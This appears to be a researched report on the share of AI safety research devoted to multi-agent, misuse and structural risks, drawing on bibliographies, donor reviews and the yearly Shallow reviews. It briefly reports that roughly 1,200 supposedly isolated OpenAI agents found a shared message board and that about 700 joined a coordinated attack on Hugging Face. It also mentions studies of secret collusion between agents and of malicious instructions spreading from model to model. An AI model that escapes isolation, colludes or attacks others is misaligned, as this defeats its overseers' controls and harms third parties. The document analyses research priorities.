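# How much AI safety research has addressed multi-agent, misuse and structural risks, 2010 to 2026

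## What does it mean to measure attention to multi-agent and structural risks?

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It includes mathematical theory, experiments on trained models, and studies of the rules and institutions that govern AI. Since at least 2020, some researchers in the field have complained that it concentrates on the risk that a single AI system will not do what its makers or users want. They say it has paid too little attention to harms that come from interactions among many AI systems, from people who use AI to do damage, and from the way AI changes competition between firms and between states.

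Papers from 2020 and 2025 make a similar complaint, that AI safety research concentrates on single AI systems. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that much of the technical research cited as relevant to catastrophic AI risk "has been focussed primarily on single/single delegation", in which one person or institution hands a task to one AI system. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, called the risks of interacting AI systems "systematically underappreciated and understudied". Later that year, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, attributed the emphasis on individual systems to the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad human-level ability, will arrive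 as one monolithic system. They think it could instead emerge from groups of less capable agents that divide up the work.

These are informed judgements. Any support cited for them consists of well-known agendas and surveys, not a tally of papers. The sources are also less independent than they look, since *Distributional AGI Safety* shares two of its five authors with the Hammond report, which has 44. And the citations do not always fit the claim. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), a paper on crime and AI agents, supports the same claim with two surveys, from 2016 and 2023. The 2023 survey appears to be one that Hammond and colleagues describe as sorting catastrophic risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs, which are not confined to single systems.

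The main reply accepts much of the pattern but disputes the blame. It holds that researchers discussed these risks early but found them harder to turn into technical work. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*, a reference page on a forum popular with safety researchers, notes that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses multipolar scenarios, futures in which several powerful AI systems or their owners hold power rather than one. When Critch described human extinction with no single culprit in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he credited several predecessors. These included work from 2016 on AI companies racing each other to the bottom on safety standards, and the blogger Scott Alexander's "ascended economy", also from 2016, a network of companies that operates without humans and gradually disregards their values. Much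 of his list consists of essays, books and policy writing, so the size of the gap depends on whether one counts these as AI safety research.

The critics themselves give the best account of why technical work lagged. Hammond and colleagues point out that systems made of many advanced agents have been rare, and that those in use ran in tightly controlled settings such as automated warehouses. They add that nobody has yet solved the simpler problem of making one advanced system behave safely, and that more agents only make it more complex. Critch and Krueger also note that if AI ever wiped out humanity, one could always describe the event as a system that "did not do what humans would have wanted", which makes it seem sufficient to think about a single system.

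Critch and Krueger do not accept that this justifies waiting. Their multiplicity thesis is that soon after one human can delegate well to one AI, there will be many of both. Suppose a company learns to delegate safely to one powerful AI. Outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The company can make money by selling copies, and rival laboratories have strong reasons to reproduce what it can do. In August 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) made the question pressing. The report, by an outside evaluation group, describes roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a shared message board. About 700 of them joined a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

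### The kinds of risk

The division of AI risks into misuse, accident and structural risks comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), a short article for the legal and security site Lawfare. It defines misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean harm, for example by faking a video for political disruption or using a drone that finds its own target. Accident risk covers harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes.

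"Accident" is a broader term than "misalignment", which most safety researchers now use for harm from an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A self-driving car that fails to recognise a pedestrian can cause an accident without pursuing an unintended aim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, therefore lists misalignment and mistakes as separate areas, alongside misuse and structural risks. The plan covers only technical approaches to misuse and misalignment. Both sides of the argument could cite it, since it acknowledges structural risk but leaves it for others or for later.

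Structural risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives, competition or institutions, rather than from a single faulty system or malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish it from misuse and accidents, where one person acting differently would usually have greatly reduced the danger, such as a criminal without access to the tool or an engineer who took more care. When a risk is structural, changing any one agent's behaviour leaves it roughly the same. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country track another's missiles and submarines, the second country might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. AI would then have raised the risk of war even if no AI system malfunctioned or took part in the fighting.

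They also ask how existing competition affects the safety of AI systems, and here the categories begin to overlap. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, though commentators had first blamed its vision. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The crash was an accident with largely structural causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post, concedes that a category defined by the importance of structural causes would have vague boundaries, which makes it difficult to sort papers by risk.

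Multi-agent risk is the risk of harm from interactions between AI systems. Hammond and colleagues divide it into three types, based on what the agents want and what their designers want of them. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, even though another outcome would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion happens when agents that are supposed to compete, such as sellers in a market, cooperate instead.

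The report includes a small experiment on miscoordination. The researchers trained one language model on American driving conventions, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they move left, then put both on the same simulated road. Models without the special training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 scenes, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. Each model followed the rule it had been trained on, and testing either one alone would have revealed no fault. The experiment is tiny and its models are old, but it isolates the kind of risk the definition covers. Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, so they leave out the general problem of alignment, which is getting an AI to do what its user or developer wants.

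Some risks are both multi-agent and structural, such as pricing programs that learn to keep petrol prices high. Others fit only one category. A nuclear crisis set off by better surveillance is structural but may involve no interaction between AI systems. A team of agents working for one firm can fail to coordinate even when no competitor is involved, which is a multi-agent risk without necessarily being a structural one.

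### One or many

Critch and Krueger classify situations by how many human stakeholders delegate and how many AI systems they delegate to, always naming the humans first. Because this classification doesn't depend on causes, its categories can overlap with any of those above. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One human stakeholder | Single/single: a person and an assistant | Single/multi: a company and its fleet of agents |
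| Several human stakeholders | Multi/single: a town whose residents share one planning system | Multi/multi: rival trading firms, each with its own algorithms |

A "single human" here can be an institution, if it is united enough for the AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave it partly to the observer whether a group of connected programs is one system or several, and allow that both views may be useful.

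The table also shows that the charge of neglect combines the complaint that research stays in the top left-hand cell with the complaint that it concentrates on misalignment as the source of harm. A paper could address one without the other. For example, a paper on a fraudster using an obedient assistant would address the second complaint, because the harm comes from misuse and involves no misalignment, but not the first, because it still concerns single/single delegation.

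### What a share needs

A claim that a risk gets, say, 5% of the field's attention depends on four choices: which work addresses the risk, which work counts as AI safety, what unit to measure both in (such as papers, dollars, people or forum posts), and what period to cover. Changing any one of them can change the figure, sometimes greatly.

Take an invented field that publishes 100 safety papers in one year and 400 in a year some time later.

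| | Earlier year | Later year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All AI safety papers | 100 | 400 |
| Papers on multi-agent risk | 10 | 24 |
| Share | 10% | 6% |

The number of papers on multi-agent risk has more than doubled, but their share has fallen by two fifths. Someone who works on the topic would be right to see new colleagues and a more active literature, while someone surveying the whole field would also be right that the topic now makes up a smaller part of it. Pooling the two years gives a share of 34 in 500, or 6.8%, which hides the decline.

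Suppose another 100 papers in the later year come from academics who study how computer programs learn to cooperate and who never use the words "AI safety". Counting them adds 100 to both the numerator and the denominator, which raises the share from 6% to just under 25% (124 of 500), even though the research is the same.

The choice of unit can change the result just as much. If a funder makes nine grants of $100,000 and one of $1 million, and only the large one concerns multi-agent risk, the topic receives 10% of the grants and about 53% of the money.

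Another problem with the numerator is that research on multiple agents is not the same as research on reducing multi-agent risk. In a November 2020 post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch rated research areas by how much they help prevent human extinction. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning, the training of several agents together by reward, only 2 out of 10 because he expected its most likely use to be helping companies deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines. He gave interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, 8 out of 10, although he placed it in the single/single class. He called the scores "entirely subjective", but counting papers with "multi-agent" in the title would include research he thought mostly unhelpful.

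### Why a small share does not prove neglect

A risk's share of AI safety research is the proportion of the work that addresses it. Calling the risk neglected means judging that share too small, which requires some view of the right share. There is no reason for the right share to be the same for every risk or to stay constant over time.

Critch's post handles this better than most statements of the charge. He defines an area's neglect by how much technical progress it has made relative to how much he thinks it needs, and he separates this from the "buzz" around it. He rated agent foundations, the theory of what agents and decisions are, the most neglected area in 2020, at 8 out of 10, and classed it as concerned with a single AI. He rated multi-agent reinforcement learning at 4 and expected it to reach 0 by 2030. So even a leading proponent of the charge did not think multi-agent research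 was always more neglected than single-AI research.

The right share of research for multi-agent risks depends first on how important they are, and disagreement about that turns on what people could manage without technical help. Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view that once single/single delegation works, people and institutions can coordinate the rest by ordinary means. Their example is the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals, agreed 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Their pessimistic counterexample is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to the trading algorithms of competing firms. They decline to predict which view will prove right, but argue for preparing anyway. A small share for multi-agent work will seem reasonable to readers who hold the optimistic view, but not to those who hold the pessimistic one.

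Tractability also matters, because a low share of research may be sensible even for a grave problem if extra effort on it yields little at present. Hammond and colleagues' explanation, that there were few real multi-agent systems to study, is an argument of this kind, but it weakens as such systems spread. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) already describes AI agents as increasingly used in multi-agent workflows, and its examples include automated financial traders and social media bots. The same share could therefore have been defensible in 2016 and be too low in 2026.

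Measuring attention also means considering who else works on these risks. Hammond and colleagues note that researchers have studied decentralised control and coordination for decades, mostly under names other than AI safety, so a safety researcher might fairly leave such problems to them. The Singapore document only partly supports this. It credits the fields of multi-agent systems and multi-agent reinforcement learning with real progress, but adds that their techniques "have yet to be translated to frontier AI systems", meaning the most capable models. Other fields covered structural risk less, at least at first. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought in 2019 that social scientists and historians were best equipped to study it, but that social scientists, outside economics and a few other exceptions, had been slow to take an interest in AI.

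## What do the bibliographies and reviews of 2010 to 2021 show?

No one has published an estimate of the share of AI safety research from 2010 to 2015 that addressed multi-agent, misuse or structural risks, and the existing lists are too incomplete to calculate one. Systematic record-keeping started late. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, dates the first in a series of annual literature reviews for donors to 2016. Riedel and Deibel, who released a bibliographic database of safety research in 2020, excluded 2015 and earlier from their analysis because organisations often lacked complete records and filling the gaps took too much work.

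Survey articles offer weak evidence that the field turned to institutions late. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), which counts publications in academic databases, lists eight general surveys of the field. Three appeared before 2016: a 2013 article on safety engineering for AGI, a 2014 survey of proposed responses to catastrophic risk from AGI, and a 2015 article on research priorities. It also lists six surveys of AI policy, none published before 2016. The evidence is weak because people can write about a subject for years before anyone surveys it.

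### The first annual review, 2016

A pseudonymous reviewer wrote the annual reviews to help donors decide where to give. By 2016 "a few charities" were working on AI risk, and the reviewer had not seen anyone compare them. The first edition discusses roughly 25 pieces of research individually, so each one makes up about four percentage points of any share calculated from it. The two largest research groups it covers were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which studies the mathematics of how agents should reason, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They spent about $1.75 million and $1.4 million respectively that year. A third group, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, had announced its founding in 2012 but still had no published research on its website in December 2016, though it had papers in peer review.

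The 2016 list contains more multi-agent work than one would expect if the field had neglected the subject. Two of the five papers the reviewer thought most valuable concern agents that reason about each other. In the first, Critch, who would later argue that the field neglected multi-agent problems, extended Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. His version applies to programs with limited computing power and lets two equally powerful programs draw conclusions about each other and so cooperate. The reviewer saw this as a warning, because some people hoped to get useful work out of untrustworthy AIs by setting up the right incentives between them. The AIs might instead cooperate with each other, which Hammond and colleagues would now call collusion.

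The second paper, mostly the work of a researcher outside MIRI, describes a class of agents in which each agent initially assigns some probability to every other agent in the class. An agent can't learn to predict another if it has ruled that agent out from the start.

Two papers out of 25 are 8%. It would also be reasonable to code Critch's paper as logic, which would lower the share to 4%. Neither figure is strong evidence of the field's priorities.

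The reviewer also named seven questions that research had neglected in 2016, none of them about conflict between AI systems. Most concerned the goals and behaviour of one AI system, such as how to stop it from tampering with its own reward. One asked how to combine the values of several people, and another asked how to stop a small group from using a head start in AI to gain undue influence over the future.

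### The database of 2016 to 2020

Riedel and Deibel also wrote mainly for donors. Their database covers research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on a very large scale. They aimed for near-complete coverage only of work that 17 organisations with an explicit safety focus produced from 2016 to 2020 in traditional formats, such as journal articles, conference papers, manuscripts and books. That came to about 360 items, or an average of 72 a year. About 570 other items cover earlier years, blog posts and work from elsewhere, with many gaps.

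Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if it was directly motivated by the challenge of making transformative AI turn out well and made a substantive contribution to that challenge. A paper did not need to mention transformative AI, but they left it out if its authors would probably have written it without that concern. They needed such a rule because far too many papers are relevant to safety for two people to catalogue them all. They also required that a paper address other researchers, though they kept books with substantial research content, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

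The motive rule affects the three risks unevenly. Economists studied competition, security researchers studied fraud and computer scientists trained agents to cooperate long before most of them had heard of transformative AI. The rule excludes most of that work, even if it is useful, which lowers the share of multi-agent or misuse research.

Riedel and Deibel sorted what remained into two groups. Technical safety covers the design and understanding of AI systems, including alignment, robustness and the foundations of decision theory. "Meta" safety covers the wider work of making AI safe, including forecasting, governance and policy. Neither group isolates any of the three risks. A paper on how two AI systems should bargain would probably count as technical, while a paper on a race between two laboratories would count as meta, alongside forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. The meta share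 therefore does not measure attention to structural risk. They hoped to add finer categories later, but none of the examples they gave (philosophy, governance, transparency and alignment) would have separated out misuse or multi-agent risk.

The yearly counts that Riedel and Deibel give in their text cover only technical papers in 2019 and 2020. They come in three versions.

| Technical safety work counted | 2019 | 2020 | Change (arithmetic) |
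| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional formats, safety organisations only | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Traditional formats, all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Including blog posts and other web content | 125 | 161 | +29% |

Technical safety research therefore shrank by a third or grew by more than a quarter, depending on what one counts. The compilers trusted the last row least, because blog posts are usually smaller pieces of work than papers and their selection of posts was haphazard. They couldn't explain the fall in the first row, which occurred at all four of the largest contributors, including DeepMind and OpenAI. Most of the fall was in conference papers, but conference papers on meta safety increased in the same year, which makes the pandemic a less likely cause. New papers also take time to reach a bibliography, but that delay should have affected both groups.

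This matters for the charge of neglect because meta safety research did not fall. If technical papers drop by 23 and meta papers hold steady, the meta share rises, and a reader could conclude that the field had begun to turn towards governance. Riedel and Deibel raised this possibility but said they found no strong evidence for it in their data. They also noted that MIRI by default no longer published its research, so part of the technical work was missing. Apart from some blog posts, the only MIRI entries in the database for 2020 were papers that had appeared as preprints several years before.

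In a comment on Riedel and Deibel's post, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt objected to the motive rule, and his objection bears on every count by organisation. He pointed to two papers with the same first author and year of publication. The database included the one with co-authors at DeepMind and omitted the other, which had four times as many citations. He suspected that the compilers were judging motive by an organisation's reputation. Riedel conceded the inconsistency but wanted to fix it by removing papers, including most of DeepMind's similar work, which he considered too closely tied to near-term problems. He added that the database was a side project and that neither compiler had the technical expertise to judge which papers were important.

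Either remedy would change the share of multi-agent research even though the research itself would be the same. Adding every good robustness paper would lower the share, and removing DeepMind's robustness papers would raise it.

### Counting by search term

Juric and colleagues, by contrast, ignored motive and searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for publications from 1985 to 2019 in 11 areas. They adjusted each query until about 90% of a sample of its results were relevant. This check doesn't measure how many relevant papers a query missed.

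This count covers a much larger and different field from the one in the 2020 database. A single journal, *Expert Systems with Applications*, supplied 249 of the technical articles, while all 17 safety organisations in the 2020 database together supplied roughly 360 items. The keyword "machine learning" appears 3,052 times, and "fuzzy systems", a much older technique for reasoning with vague categories, appears 929 times. Much of this work tries to make ordinary prediction software easier to explain. Interpretability and explainability together were the biggest source of growth.

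None of the 11 areas is multi-agent risk or misuse. The technical areas follow a three-part scheme of specification (stating what a system is for), robustness (keeping it working under disturbance) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it in operation). All three concern a single system, and nothing in the scheme prompts a search for what happens when two well-functioning systems interact. Because nobody searched for multi-agent research, the study can't show that it was scarce.

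AI policy is the topic closest to structural risk, and the authors did search for it. They found no significant amount of work until 2018, then two years of strong growth. The volume was so small that they saw no point in ranking the journals. One of the six policy surveys they cite concerns a race to build AGI. Their best-known complaint is of a "severe lack" of concrete policy suggestions, but they say in the same sentence that many papers on AI governance exist. The complaint is therefore partly about how vague the work was, which a count of papers would not measure.

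Their classification may have seemed complete because they call value alignment the most important long-term topic, reasoning that AI systems whose goals match ours would have no incentive to harm us. That may be true of one system and the people it serves, but the argument does not cover Critch and Krueger's multi/multi cases, where each AI may serve its own side faithfully.

Juric and colleagues acknowledge that their queries may over- or undercount, that some kinds of research seldom reach peer-reviewed outlets, and that they did not read all the papers. They add that a considerable amount of interesting work appeared only on preprint servers or in blogs and their comments. This gap is serious for this question because Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, for example, was a forum post.

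### The 2021 review, sorted by risk

The annual donor reviews did cover forum posts. The writer of a newsletter on alignment research, who focused on technical work, called the 2020 edition a stark demonstration of how much the newsletter had missed. The last edition, for 2021, covers December 2020 to November 2021 and gives each entry one informal tag, such as "Policy" or "Interpretability". There is no tag for misuse or structural risk, and the closest to multi-agent risk is "GameTheory".

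No one has published a tally of these entries by type of risk, so the one below is original. It covers all 110 tagged entries, including a podcast, a short story and a job board. Each entry counts towards at most one risk, and only if its title or the reviewer's summary makes that risk a main subject. The looser column adds six entries that deal less directly with rivalry between states or AI's effects on society.

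| Main subject | Strict count | Looser count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-agent risk | 7 (6%) | 7 (6%) |
| Misuse risk | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) |
| Structural risk | 8 (7%) | 14 (13%) |
| Anything else | 94 (85%) | 88 (80%) |

Six of the seven multi-agent entries have the game theory tag. The seventh is on cooperative AI, which studies how machines and people with different goals can find common ground. The strict structural entries include Critch's post, a history of the failed 1946 American plan for international control of nuclear technology, and an article on whether European competition law would let AI developers cooperate on safety. Others cover jobs, international law, military power and arms control verification. The six looser additions include a study of how the Chinese military uses AI and a forecast of explosive economic growth. Another coder might well move the two entries on military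 AI and arms control to misuse, which would then have three entries.

The only entry clearly about misuse was a test of whether OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could write tweets and slanted articles for a disinformation campaign. It came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank that mostly hired people with a background in politics.

The "anything else" row is mostly forecasting, ethics, general policy and introductory overviews, not research on misalignment. Only 30 of the 110 entries have tags for technical research. Of those, 24 broadly concern the goals, reasoning or inner workings of a single system, and six concern game theory. The multi-agent share of technical entries is therefore 20%, more than three times its share of the whole list.

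Four of the six game theory entries behind that 20% came from one small organisation, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which gives priority to preventing suffering and does much of its work on conflict between agents. Without those four, multi-agent research would make up 2 of the 26 remaining technical entries on the list, or about 8%. Most of this work could therefore have stopped in 2021 if one group had lost its funding.

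The selection of entries also reflects the reviewer's tastes. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley published far more than most groups, and the review covers only a sample of its papers that interested the reviewer. The reviewer doubted that essays on strategy added much, thought worries about unemployment were exaggerated, and expected lobbying the general public on AI policy to do more harm than good. Someone with those views might well have left out structural work that another reader would have listed, although 14 of the entries came from the Washington think tank alone.

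The entry on Critch's post also contains a substantive disagreement. Critch had argued that competition could force companies run by AI to sacrifice human interests until people die out, even if the AI systems started out aligned. The reviewer replied that intense competition normally benefits customers. Companies under that pressure could not afford to fortify themselves against humanity, and would be foolish to antagonise their buyers. The reviewer thought the argument worked better if the companies were exploiting weak property rights, in which case the remedy might resemble a carbon tax. This reply is close to the optimistic view that Critch and Krueger describe. It assumes that people would still have the wealth and legal power to make a company pay for harming them, which Critch expected them to lose.

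The author later said the series had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and that it was never clear how many people it helped. Another forum user offered to pay for reviews of 2022 and 2023.

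## What do the yearly field reviews since 2023 show?

Two years after the last donor review, Gavin Leech of Arb Research started the Shallow reviews, a yearly series with editions for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Leech and his co-authors, who vary by edition, use the word "shallow" because they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spend only an hour or two on each entry.

The donor reviews listed papers, but the Shallow reviews list research agendas. An agenda can be one person's theory, a laboratory's programme, or an approach shared by people who have never met. In the 2024 edition, the smallest agenda has an estimated half a full-time worker and the largest has more than 1,000, so a share calculated by counting agendas gives both the same weight.

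### A heading for cooperation, 2023 and 2024

The 2023 edition included an agenda if Leech had heard of it and at least one person had worked on it recently. He left out governance and advocacy because he thought such work attracts attention anyway, and he did not look for academics who do similar research without calling it alignment. He warned that the list probably contained more than ten false claims.

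The review lists about 50 agendas under four topic headings. Two of them come under "Understand cooperation", which covers the game theory of AI systems dealing with each other and with people. One is the Center on Long-Term Risk, which produced most of the game theory entries in the 2021 donor review and had an estimated 15 full-time staff on this work. The other is the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), with seven. Another relevant agenda, listed under evaluations, is that of Alignment of Complex Systems, a group where four people were studying how language models interact, partly to shift research away from its focus on single systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the Hammond report, is not among the agendas because Leech moved it to an appendix on organisations that support research.

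Leech, posting as "technicalities", searched more widely for the second edition with Stag and colleagues (2024). They collected papers from a preprint server and machine learning conferences, gathered every Alignment Forum post and reviewed the top 100 by votes and novelty. They still chose what to include by "vibes", meaning whether the work seemed relevant to them.

"Understand cooperation" now had four entries. Two were again the Center on Long-Term Risk and FOCAL, a lab that wanted advanced AI to use what the lab regards as proper game theory. The third, on pluralistic alignment and collective intelligence, covered work on fitting AI to a wider range of human values and on using AI to help people coordinate. The fourth was a handful of papers on alternatives to utility theory, the standard model of an agent as maximising a single score.

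Only the Center on Long-Term Risk and FOCAL worked directly on how AI systems treat one another. A researcher on collective intelligence commented that the work was "not really 'technical AI safety'", although it was aimed at two of the problems on the reviewers' list. FOCAL submitted the criticism that its own plan was not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI. A strict reader could therefore count only one or two entries under the heading.

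A more generous count would include the multi-agent research that the reviewers placed outside the cooperation heading, which was a good part of the 2024 total. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* has an entry on red-teaming, the practice of attacking models to find their faults, and at least four of its roughly 20 outputs concern several models at once. These include studies of secret collusion between AI agents, malicious instructions that spread from model to model, and attackers who combine models that are each safe alone. By comparison, the entries for the Center on Long-Term Risk and FOCAL list only six outputs between them, one of which is about how to reconcile conflicting feedback from humans.

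### "Multi-agent first", 2025

The third edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), covers the year to 30 November 2025 and is much larger. *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, explains the search. The team collected every paper on the preprint server whose title or abstract contained "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They added every Alignment Forum post, the AI posts on LessWrong and several other people's reading lists. A language model removed irrelevant links and suggested an agenda for each of the rest. The team then checked the remaining links and sorted them again by hand.

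For the first time, multi-agent work has a top-level heading, "Multi-agent first", with six agendas.

| Agenda | What it is about | Listed outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aligning to context | Fitting AI to a role, such as adviser, within good human practices and institutions | 8 |
| Aligning to the social contract | Deriving an AI's values from an idealised civic debate | 8 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Using game theory to predict how AI agents behave together | 12 |
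| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | Testing and auditing systems made of several AIs | 12 |
| Aligned to who? | Taking account of many people's values and cultures | 9 |
| Aligning what? | Aligning institutions, economies or human-AI interactions, not only single agents | 13 |
| Total (arithmetic) | | 62 |

The review counts the outputs for each agenda but gives no overall share, so the percentages here are calculated from its counts. Excluding the entries for individual companies, it lists 74 agendas with a total of 772 outputs. Multi-agent work accounts for 62 of the outputs (8.0%) and 6 of the agendas (8.1%). Most of the other outputs are on studying and controlling what models do (222), interpretability (202) and evaluations (183), which together make up 79% of the total.

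The 8% figure is too high for multi-agent risk alone, because the heading also covers other work. Only the two agendas on aligning multiple AIs deal directly with interaction between AI systems, and they have 24 outputs, or 3.1% of the total. By comparison, sparse coding, one technique for breaking a model's internal activity into separate features, has 44 outputs.

Three other agendas, with 25 outputs, concern whose values or practices an AI should follow: aligning to context, aligning to the social contract, and "Aligned to who?". That question would arise even with only one AI system in the world, and it belongs in the part of Critch and Krueger's table where many people share one system. The 13 outputs under "Aligning what?" cover AI-assisted institutions and economies, which is close to structural risk, but also competing drives inside a single AI. Including all 13 would raise the narrower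 count to 37 outputs, or 4.8%.

These sums are approximate because a work can appear in the review more than once. For example, a paper on consistency training, which teaches a model not to be swayed by flattery or trick prompts, is listed under both Google DeepMind and post-training. Leaving out the companies avoids that sort of repeat, and putting their 54 outputs back would give 62 of 826, or 7.5%. Some works are still repeated between topics, and the review's totals don't show how many, since it gives about 700 links in one place and about 800 in another. If there were 700 distinct works and none of the 62 was a repeat, the share would be just under 9%. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety also credits OpenAI with 12 outputs on the website but 13 in the forum post. Corrections of this size would leave the share somewhere near 8%.

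A commenter on the forum post reported errors in the entry for AE Studio, a consultancy that does its own alignment research. The entry listed three outputs, which the commenter described as "our work". The commenter said the links were correct but the titles appeared to be invented. A critique listed in the same entry did not seem to exist, and its web address was plainly a placeholder. The commenter suspected a language model was responsible and did not know how many other entries had the same fault. The reviewers had used language models to extract details from links, though they said they limited the models to simple tasks and watched the results closely.

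A false title on a working link does not change a count, and three outputs are 0.4% of 772. Misfiled papers would matter more for the multi-agent share, because the two core agendas have only 24 outputs and eight misfiled papers would change that count by a third. The language model also proposed an agenda for each link. The team re-sorted the links by hand, but no one appears to have published a check of the result.

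### What the scope leaves out

The share for 2025 covers only multi-agent research, because the reviewers deliberately left out most research on misuse and structural risk. They define AI safety as technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large *unintended* negative effects. This largely excludes misuse, since someone who uses an AI to build a weapon intends the harm. The reviewers also state that they ignore misuse, policy, strategy, resilience and indirect risk, among other things. "Indirect risk" covers much of what other writers call structural risk.

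The review barely covers misuse because of a rule about its scope, and the reviewers did not look for work on it. Its thin coverage therefore doesn't show whether safety researchers neglect misuse or address it elsewhere.

The list still includes some misuse work. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) lists six papers that test whether models have dangerous knowledge of biological and chemical weapons. The agenda on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, has five outputs on stopping people from retraining them for malicious ends. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025) lists six outputs on filters and monitors, which are partly meant to watch for misuse. Together these make 17 outputs, or 2.2% of the list (arithmetic). Adding the agendas on unlearning and data filtering, which remove dangerous knowledge from models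 or keep it out of them, gives 39, or 5.1%. Neither percentage estimates misuse's share of safety research, because not every output in those five agendas is about misuse and an unknown amount of misuse research lies outside the list. The agendas do show that technical work on misuse and on misalignment often uses the same methods, which makes it hard to exclude misuse cleanly.

Structural risk gets less attention. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches research agendas to 13 standard alignment problems from a 2023 list by the researcher known as davidad. The most popular problem, with 29 agendas, is that goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations. Only three agendas address the problem that someone else will deploy an unsafe superintelligence first, which the website attributes to competitive pressure. Four address whether the transition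 to powerful AI will be fair and avoid concentrating power. None of the 13 problems is conflict or collusion between AI systems.

The rule partly explains those low numbers too. In the 2024 edition, the reviewers warned that the competition and fairness problems were largely outside their scope and would appear only rarely and with large errors. The missing entry for conflict between AIs is more significant because it comes from the list of problems rather than the reviewers' search. Anyone recording work on conflict in this scheme would have to file it under another problem.

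The search terms probably lower the multi-agent share as well. A paper on trading programs that learn to collude would enter the pool only if it used one of the search phrases, one of the 120 researchers wrote it, or the team came across it themselves or in one of their reading lists. The reviewers also leave out standards, so technical rules for how agents identify themselves to one another might not qualify. The 8% is best read as the multi-agent share of the work that safety researchers label technical safety.

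### Can the three editions show a trend?

No one has published a comparison of multi-agent work across the three editions, so the table below is an original count of agendas. It leaves out the chapters for individual companies and miscellaneous organisations, which the reviewers arranged differently each year. The third row counts every agenda under the multi-agent heading. The last row counts agendas mainly about how AI systems interact, wherever the reviewers put them.

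| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heading | Understand cooperation | Understand cooperation | Multi-agent first |
| All topic agendas | about 50 | 47 | 74 |
| Agendas under the heading | 2 (4%) | 4 (9%) | 6 (8%) |
| Agendas on AI systems interacting | 3 (6%) | 2 (4%) | 2 (3%) |

Attention appears to have doubled between 2023 and 2024 and then levelled off by the broader count, but to have halved over the two years by the narrower one. A single agenda accounts for about two percentage points in the first two editions, so including one group of four people changes the 2023 figure by half.

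The reviewers also changed what they counted as an agenda. In 2024 the Center on Long-Term Risk and FOCAL had separate entries under the cooperation heading. For 2025 the reviewers made their agendas "less charisma-based" and organised them by type of solution. The two organisations lost their entries, and most of their game theory would now fit into the single agenda on theory for aligning multiple AIs. The number of agendas can therefore fall without any drop in the amount of work. In 2023 Leech listed each piece of work in only one place, while in 2025 the same paper could appear in several.

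A third measure, the share of listed outputs, hardly changed from 2024 to 2025, though the number of works more than doubled. The 2024 edition lists six outputs for the Center on Long-Term Risk and FOCAL, 2% of its roughly 300 links, or about 3% with the four red-teaming papers. The 2025 edition lists 24 outputs on aligning multiple AIs, 3% of roughly 800 links.

The reviewers list about 200 links for 2023, 300 for 2024 and 800 for 2025, but that increase can't all be growth in research. They say the jump came because they "looked harder and the field has grown", and they estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year. Growth at that rate would account for about 60 of the 500 extra links in 2025 (20% of 300), and the wider search for most of the others.

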